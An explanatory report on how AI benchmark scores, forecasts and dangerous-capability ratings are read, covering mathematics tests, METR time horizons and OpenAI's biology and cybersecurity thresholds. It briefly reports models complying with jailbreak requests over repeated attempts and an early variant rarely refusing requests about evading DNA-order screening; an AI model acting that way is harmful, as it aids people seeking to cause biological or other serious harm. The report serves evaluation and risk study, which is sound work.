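Differences in test conditions still produce conflicting scores. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments. The test's own measurers got 63%, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, that it used its own software and changed two settings to match real use more closely. Both scores may be right, but a condition that might account for a 37-point difference should be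 reported more prominently than in a footnote.

The same announcement reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws found in the previous three months. Readers who went beyond the opening paragraphs could see both scores. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the gap doesn't prove that Astra had memorised the older ones.

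### From about 5% to 97.6%

Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. All the models together had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. According to QbitAI, Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months later, some AI model had solved every one.

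| Period | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | 1 of 48 |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | probably 40 of 41 |

OpenAI's announcement gives a percentage for Astra but no count. The natural reading is that Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4, but this is an inference. Solving 40 would give 97.56% and solving 39 would give 95.1%, so 40 is the only whole number that fits a single run on the full private set. Two other scores in OpenAI's table also fit whole numbers, with Claude Opus 5's 73.2% equal to 30 of 41 and Claude Fable 5's 87.8% equal to 36. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% doesn't fit, because 34 of 41 is 82.9%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs for that model, used a slightly different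 set or made a rounding error.

QbitAI's headline announced that Astra had broken through Tier 4, "the last high wall" of AI mathematics. The article is more careful. It explains that "all solved" counts every attempt by every model, and that Astra contributed by solving the one problem no other model had solved. Astra must have missed at least one problem that another attempt had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The article also mentions that Astra resolved only two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, so someone who read to the end would not conclude that AI could now solve every problem in mathematics.

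The test changed while scores rose from 5% to 97.6%. Epoch AI gave models a token budget ten times as large from November 2025, and in June 2026 it corrected or removed 19 faulty Tier 4 problems. The repairs explain very little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems were private and impossible to get right in July 2025, the three problems that models had solved would be about 10% of the 29 sound ones. The score would still have risen from 10% to 97.6% in 14 months.

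In this case, the early headlines and Epoch AI's own forecast were the poorer guide to later progress. The 5% figure was accurate when Epoch AI measured it. The mistake was to predict how long the problems would remain hard for AI from how hard they were for people.

### A "C–" in research mathematics

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. On 10 June 2026, Scientific American reported the results of the project's second round under the headline "AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet".

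In American schools a C– is a mark of about 70%, given for barely adequate work on material taught in class. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different exam, with ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the problems' authors tried them on standard versions of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help, and about 30 expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

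The best system was ProofCouncil, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It submitted nine proofs, and six passed. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from submitting a tenth, on a problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved by itself. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved that problem too. Scientific American gave the system's score as "six or seven" because some proofs fell close to the pass mark.

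Even the figure of six depends on what counts as solved. The referees put each proof in one of four categories, and a proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The "major revisions" category was for proofs whose approach might work but which needed substantial repair.

| What counts as solved | ProofCouncil (9 submitted) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (10 submitted) | At least one of the four systems |
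|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 2 | 2 | 3 of 10 |
| Also minor revisions | 6 | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Also major revisions | 7 | 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Total cost | $3,186 | $117 | – |

The pass mark was reasonable. Referees were to ask for minor revisions only if they were confident enough in a specialist's ability to fix the proof that they wouldn't need to see it again. Some of the proofs that received minor revisions were mathematically correct and lost marks only for missing citations. But a headline reporting three problems solved, or seven, would have been equally accurate, and readers can't tell from a C– which standard the graders used.

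The headline of Howlett (2026), *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, would on its own make a reader think of a weak student. The article was much better. It gave the count in the subheading, explained the pass mark, and reported that some wrong answers had cost almost $1,000. Its readers would learn that a machine had written acceptable proofs for most of a set of new research problems in a day, along with a lot of rubbish.

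Nature's headline "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test" is true only in a limited sense. The test included only problems that someone had already solved, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten. No person tried all ten, and the authors had not worked to a 24-hour limit. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind Problem 6, for which two AI systems produced essentially flawless proofs.

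The order of difficulty also differed between people and AI. Larry Guth estimated that he spent about two weeks on Problem 4, working on it a third of the time, and no AI system solved it. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder. She thought they tended to be further from anything in the literature.

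Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A score of six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate between 26% and 88% on similar problems.

First Proof's first round, in February 2026, produced conflicting figures for another reason. The organisers tested public models and found correct proofs for two of the ten problems. OpenAI ran an unreleased model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. Howlett (2026), writing in Scientific American under the headline *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, began by saying that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, and then said that it was too early to know how many problems AI had solved.

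Six days later, OpenAI withdrew its claim for Problem 2 and said that at least five of the other proofs were likely to be correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its process was less clean than a controlled test. Staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they had picked the best of several attempts. "Two of ten" and "five of ten" therefore describe different models under different rules. "Five of ten" would overstate what a mathematician could get from a public model alone, while OpenAI's unreleased model could do better than "two of ten" with help.

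OpenAI handled the withdrawal well. It had published all ten attempts, so experts could find the error within days. Nobody outside the company could have found it from a claim of "60%" alone. OpenAI also stated the problem in its correction.

The C– was soon out of date. In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round. Its headline began "Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems" and added that the one open-weight entrant had solved none. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. Between them, the systems solved all ten. The headline gives a count and a denominator, and includes a failure as well as the success. Its weak point is "up to", since readers may not realise that the nine came from an elaborate system costing about 50 times as much as the model alone.

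The organisers counted ProofCouncil's earlier result as seven and concluded that the leading systems had improved. They are probably right, but the two scores are weak evidence. The problems were new, and if the two rounds had been equally hard and the system no better, a gap at least as large as that between seven and nine would occur by chance more than half the time.

### What readers make of the numbers

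There seem to be no published studies of how people interpret AI benchmark scores. The cases above can show what each headline figure left out and which wrong conclusions it allowed, but not how many readers drew those conclusions or whether a score for each tier would have prevented those mistakes.

Even specialists may expect too much from one number. Glazer, who knew the FrontierMath problems better than almost anyone, reportedly expected after the 25.2% announcement that o3 would easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Then o3-mini came out with a similar reported score, and people with competition experience found that the public version did badly on olympiad-style proofs. OpenAI had given the model much more time to reason in its own test, which partly explains the gap. This is only one expert's reported reaction.

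The source of a result may also affect how journalists present it. Silicon Reckoner's blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* notes that coverage of First Proof's first round had a markedly different tone from earlier reports on AI and mathematics, and that for once the industry had not sponsored the project. That fits the contrast between the o3 and First Proof headlines, but a few articles aren't enough to separate the effect of sponsorship from that of the results.

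An inexpensive experiment could answer part of this question. Researchers could give one group of readers a model's overall score, another its ability estimate, a third its scores by tier and a fourth the list of problems it had solved. Each group would predict which of several other problems the model could solve, and the researchers would compare the predictions with the model's results. First Proof has already published the problems, proofs and referees' reports that such an experiment would need.

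## Can partial scores be projected forward?

Epoch AI relied on judgement when it wrote that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. Another common way to forecast is to plot a benchmark's past scores against time and extend the line. That can fail even if models improve at a steady pace, because a score rises quickly only while many items have a difficulty close to the models' ability.

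### Half the items easy, half hard

Suppose the Rasch formula holds for a benchmark with half its items at difficulty −2 and half at 4. A new model comes out every year, each one unit of ability better than the last.

| Ability | Easy half | Hard half | Score | Straight line through the first three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2% | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 55% |
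| 3 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 87% | 70% |

After three years the score has risen by exactly five points a year, and a straight line predicts 70% for the last model, which gets 87%. Ability grew by one unit every year, though many people would conclude from the scores that progress had sped up.

A forecast from the same benchmark can also be too high. Models with abilities of −3, −2 and −1 would score 13%, 25% and 37%, and a line through those scores predicts 72% at an ability of 2. The score in the table is only 55%, so progress would appear to have stalled.

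With n items, the score s rises with ability θ at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{d\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i(1-P_i),$$

where Pᵢ is the chance of solving item i. Each term is the item's Fisher information, which is close to zero unless the item's difficulty is near the model's ability. At an ability of 1, the model is about equally far from both groups and the score rises by only 4.5 points per unit of ability. At 4 it has reached the hard group and the score rises by 12.6.

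A forecaster who saw separate results for the two halves could do much better. The odds of solving a hard item grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, from 0.018 to 0.050 to 0.135. Continuing that growth gives solve rates of 27%, 50% and 73% for the next three years, which is exactly right because the example follows the formula. Real counts would be less helpful. If the hard half has 50 items, the first three models would solve about one, two and six of them, and a rough 95% interval for the yearly growth factor, based on the first and last of those counts, runs from 0.9 to 7.6. Knowing the spread of difficulty therefore helps, but the forecast stays imprecise until models have solved a fair number of the hard items.

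All-or-nothing marking can produce a similar jump. In 2022 researchers reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as language models grew, and in 2023 others replied that much of the suddenness came from how the tests were marked. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The same arithmetic applies to any item with many steps and no partial credit.

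### More attempts at the same items

A developer can also raise a score by giving the same model more attempts. How fast pass@k rises depends on how the model's single-attempt chances vary from item to item. For example, it rises faster at first when the model has a 50% chance on every item than when its chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Attempts per item | Items still unsolved, all chances 50% | Items still unsolved, chances spread evenly |
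|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | practically none | 1% |
| 999 | practically none | 0.1% |

The two benchmarks give the same score with one attempt. As the number of attempts k increases, the failure rate falls exponentially on the first benchmark but only as 1/(k + 1) on the second.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why real benchmarks often behave like the second. A model with chance p on an item fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ when p is small. Suppose that near zero the share of items with chance p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, for some positive number b. Averaging the failures over all items gives, for large k,

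$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where C and Γ(b) are constants. Average failure therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts. After k attempts, the items still unsolved are mostly those with a chance below about 1/k, and the share of such items shrinks only as k⁻ᵇ. The even spread in the table is the case b = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average is evidence that the benchmark has many items with very small chances.

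They checked this on 128 contest mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of small open models, and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had used to try to get leading models to break their safety rules. Failure fell exponentially on each item, while the average across items generally followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. It did not strongly resist any of the requests, and its average failure fell faster than any power law.

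The exponent b determines what extra attempts are worth. Halving the remaining failures takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, but about ten times as many if b is 0.3. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Two points can't show whether its results follow a power law, but if they do, b is about 0.27 and even 10,000 attempts would raise the score only to about 90%. (This uses the paper's measure, the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as average failure once failures are rare.)

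Schaeffer and colleagues predict results at large k by fitting a distribution to the items' chances of being solved in a single attempt, then calculating pass@k from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages. The forecast is still an extrapolation about items the model has never solved, some of which may be faulty. 200 attempts per item are too few to distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a million, but a forecast for a million attempts depends on that difference.

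### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon tries to avoid the difficulties of projecting a percentage by expressing ability as a length of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and asked how long a task could be before a model's chance of success fell to 50%. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it, METR fits a curve for each model of the form

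$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are numbers that the fit chooses for the model. The curve crosses 50% at t = 2^(α/β), the 50% time horizon. This is close to the Rasch formula, with the logarithm of human time in place of an item's difficulty. A straight line on METR's chart, which has a logarithmic scale, therefore means steady growth in ability, and in hours it means exponential growth.

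The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve, on which each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

The shape of the curve matters a lot at higher levels of reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* discusses the idea that a model fails at a constant rate throughout a task, much as radioactive atoms decay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Applied to GPT-5, the two curves give these horizons:

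| Chance of success | METR's type of curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 2 minutes |

They agree at 50% but differ fourfold at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish much faster. The horizon applies mainly to self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark. The human times are for a skilled person new to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

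A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. So a time horizon leaves out much of what a benchmark percentage leaves out, including which tasks of a given length the model can do.

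### Too few long tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model solves and longer ones that it fails. It already had too few of the longer tasks in December 2025, when it published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people more than eight hours, but only five of those had measured human times. The next month, a progress report from METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated.

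By then METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimates had also become more sensitive to METR's method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

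Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the easy ones and could change the doubling time.

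Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 measures.

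This affects METR's trend less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities from their own item response fit, without converting them into time, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons after rescaling. METR's chart seems to be better for tracking growth in ability than for converting ability into minutes or hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than about 30 hours might bring another flat stretch, or a steep one, which could be seen in their plots but not detected by checks on a straight-line fit.

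METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a work week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, whose human completion times METR had to estimate, and some tasks that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

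Timing people on tasks gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating each task's difficulty from model results and converting it into human time, using tasks on which people have already been timed. That would be cheap, but for tasks longer than any of those, it depends on the relationship that Nguyen and Fithian warn about.

### Steady lines that bend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines whole-benchmark scores on one scale. The best score on it appears to have risen at a steady rate until April 2024 and at a steady rate about 90% faster since then, according to Epoch AI. Growth in METR's horizon also sped up, by 40%, starting in October 2024. The changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024, reasoning models have raised the top score on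 the index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

Someone who extended the old trend line in April 2024 would have predicted only a little over half of the growth that followed. The error came from a change in pace, not from the spread of item difficulties, and no analysis of earlier scores could have predicted when the pace would change.

The two kinds of error add up. In the two-group example, suppose ability has just reached 2 and then grows by 1.9 units in a year instead of 1.

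| Forecast for the next year | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight line through past scores | 60% |
| Correct difficulty spread, old pace | 63% |
| Actual result, with the faster pace | 74% |

The straight-line forecast is 14 points too low. Three of those points come from ignoring the spread in difficulty and 11 from the change of pace, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the items would still have been 11 points too low. The split would differ with a longer forecast or a different starting point.

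*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used this kind of scale to estimate that leading models gain about 0.6 units of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extended that trend as a "naive forecast". This avoids the plateau problem to the extent that the scale is sound, but it assumes a constant pace. Nobody appears to have published an accuracy score for that forecast, or for any forecast built from results on individual items, so the case for such methods rests more on the arithmetic than on a record of success.

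### How past forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

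Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was among the worst misses. In March 2025 he wrote that if the trend continued, models would score 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

If the Rasch formula holds, averaging over items of mixed difficulty can only shrink a change in odds, so the change in the odds of the overall score gives a minimum for the growth in ability. The best models' score of 94% has about 33 times the odds of Todd's figure of 32%. Their ability was therefore at least 3.5 units above the level that would have produced Todd's figure, whatever the spread of difficulties.

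Missing the 2024 acceleration wouldn't explain a forecast as low as Todd's, which allowed for only seven points of improvement in almost two years over the 25% that OpenAI had reported for o3. A forecaster who started from that 25% and expected ability to grow at the old pace would have predicted only about half of the growth that occurred. The resulting forecast would be 72% if all the problems were equally hard, and 56% on the two-group benchmark.

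The test also changed, with larger token budgets and repairs to 42% of its problems. But even if every repaired error had made it impossible to earn credit for a problem, a model that solves 94% of sound problems would still have scored about 55% on the old version. The forecast therefore missed mainly because it expected too little progress, and the repairs made the miss look larger.

Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI compared a survey's median predictions for 2025 with the results at the end of the year.

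| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, while the other two forecasts were too low by 13 and 20 points. The FrontierMath result was also already above the figure Todd had given for a year later. One close match doesn't show that the forecasters understood the benchmark's mix of difficulties, because errors about that mix can cancel errors about the pace of progress.

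METR's horizon gives a cleaner test of the pace, because people who forecast it usually work on the logarithmic scale. In Kwa and colleagues' paper, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Projecting each of these trends over the 17 months from o3's release in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra gives very different horizons.

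| Doubling time used | Projected horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run average) | 10 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | 13 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 26 hours |
| 110 days (about 3.6 months, the latest estimate) | 48 hours |

The reported figure is about 40 hours, though it comes from a revised set of tasks. Growth stayed reasonably close to exponential, but not at the long-run pace. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that the trend might have accelerated, but they couldn't know whether the acceleration would last.

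Ajeya Cotra faced the same uncertainty. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged the forecast much too conservative. It implied a doubling about every five months. At the latest reported pace, 5 hours would become 50 in a year. That is not far above her 80th percentile, so her forecast was low but not absurd.

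Some expectations were too high. In the August 2025 post, ryan_greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon had just been estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. The argument was that developers would greatly expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and that this would produce a large jump. They did expand it, but the jump didn't come. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, if its noisy estimate is right.

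### From benchmark tasks to real work

A forecast can also get the trend right but fail when someone converts it into another measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on how well AI did real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

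"Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, less than a tenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks. The two numbers are compatible because METR's tasks mostly come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a researcher's request may depend on weeks of earlier conversations and have no agreed test of success.

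OpenAI's agents may be closer to METR's trend in their rate of improvement on real work than in their current level. In March, they had completed 23% of tasks of that length. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the rise to 46% amounts to nearly two doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every 3.8 months. But that relationship between success and length comes from a different set of tasks, and Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. It therefore remains unclear whether performance on real work is improving at the rate of METR's trend from a lower level or falling further behind it.

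## What does partial success mean for dangerous-capability thresholds?

Developers also use partial scores to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The decision has to be yes or no, but the test results are usually mixed.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds: High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. Those appear in the system card, a report that OpenAI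 publishes with each major model.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built more of the caution into their rules. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, and the company's testers set alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches those levels. Anthropic has asked whether it can rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model didn't need them, although it had not concluded that the model did.

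### Three biology tests out of four

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how test scores become a rating. Its biology tests have two levels of difficulty, High and Critical. The High tests cover laboratory troubleshooting, the kind of help a novice would need to work with a known pathogen. The Critical tests require predictions about experimental data, mostly unpublished, as a proxy for the design work an expert would need to create a new threat. Each test has an "indicative threshold".

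| Test | Level | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published lab protocols | High | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit lab knowledge | High | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | High | 36% | 48% | 63% |
| Packaging of a gene-therapy virus | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 | – |
| Protein function | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
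| Virus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Astra passed three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones, so OpenAI "precautionarily" treated it as High, not Critical. OpenAI did not average the tests or require the model to pass all of them. OpenAI said that laboratory studies with people might later change the conclusion.

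The thresholds are also judgements. For three of the High tests, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the three newest Critical tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting a threshold was difficult.

Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Its plain score is 63%, which is below the threshold, but the score rises to 90% if all refusals count as successes. These two scores imply that, of the 60 questions, Astra got 38 right, got 6 wrong and declined to answer 16 fully. It was right on 86% of the questions it did answer, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what it knows.

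OpenAI's marking also makes some virology questions harder than others. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks out exactly the true ones. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get 66% of four-statement questions right but only 35% of ten-statement ones. Human experts averaged 22% under this rule, so a threshold of 31% is more demanding than it looks.

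OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed, those on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra would have passed one High test out of two instead of three out of four, even though the model would be the same. Replacing a saturated test is sensible, but the rating has to stay in place after the tests it was based on are retired.

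A capability rating also doesn't measure whether the model will refuse a dangerous request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability from earlier models and no distinct step up. But an early variant, tested with OpenAI's external filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

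### When one success is enough

OpenAI expects that someone misusing a model to cause biological harm would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting at several stages. If so, a model that answers most laboratory questions correctly would be more useful to that person than one that solves a few very hard questions and fails the rest, and an average over many questions is a reasonable measure of biological risk.

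An attacker may need to succeed only once. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). One of the flaws Astra found would let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used cloud database. A model that solved only that challenge would score 0.4%, and most readers would assume the model was harmless.

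The failures still matter to the decision. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity after testing it on other targets.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas.

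Both sets of results can be right. Irregular's tests ran without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. Seven failures are also compatible with a success rate as high as 35% on similar challenges. It is harder to judge whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI published no number for "many", so an outsider can't check that part of the decision by counting.

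Averages across skills can mislead in the same way as averages across items. Irregular also tested skills separately.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Average | 77% | 84% |
| All three needed, if independent | 41% | 52% |

Astra's average is 84%, but an operation that needs all three skills would succeed only about half the time. Almost all the failures would come from evasion, where Astra barely improved on Sol. If nobody is watching the operation, evasion hardly matters and Astra's success rate would be close to 100%.

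### Twenty steps in a row

Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps. Suppose a task has 20, a model completes each with the same reliability p, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is p²⁰. The model completes step i only if it has succeeded at every step up to i, so the average number of steps completed before a failure is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20} p^i = \frac{p(1-p^{20})}{1-p}.$$

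| Reliability per step | Whole task succeeds | Average steps completed | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 73% |
| 95% | 36% | 12 | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 18 | nearly certain |

The completion rate measures the current danger, but the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning because it starts to rise while completions are still too rare to see. At 80% reliability per step, ten attempts would most likely produce no completions, but the average of four steps would still show testers that the model had made some progress. If the average rose to eight, anyone willing to make ten attempts would probably complete the task at least once.

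However, readers can easily mistake "eight steps out of 20" for failure, when that model finishes the task about once in eight attempts.

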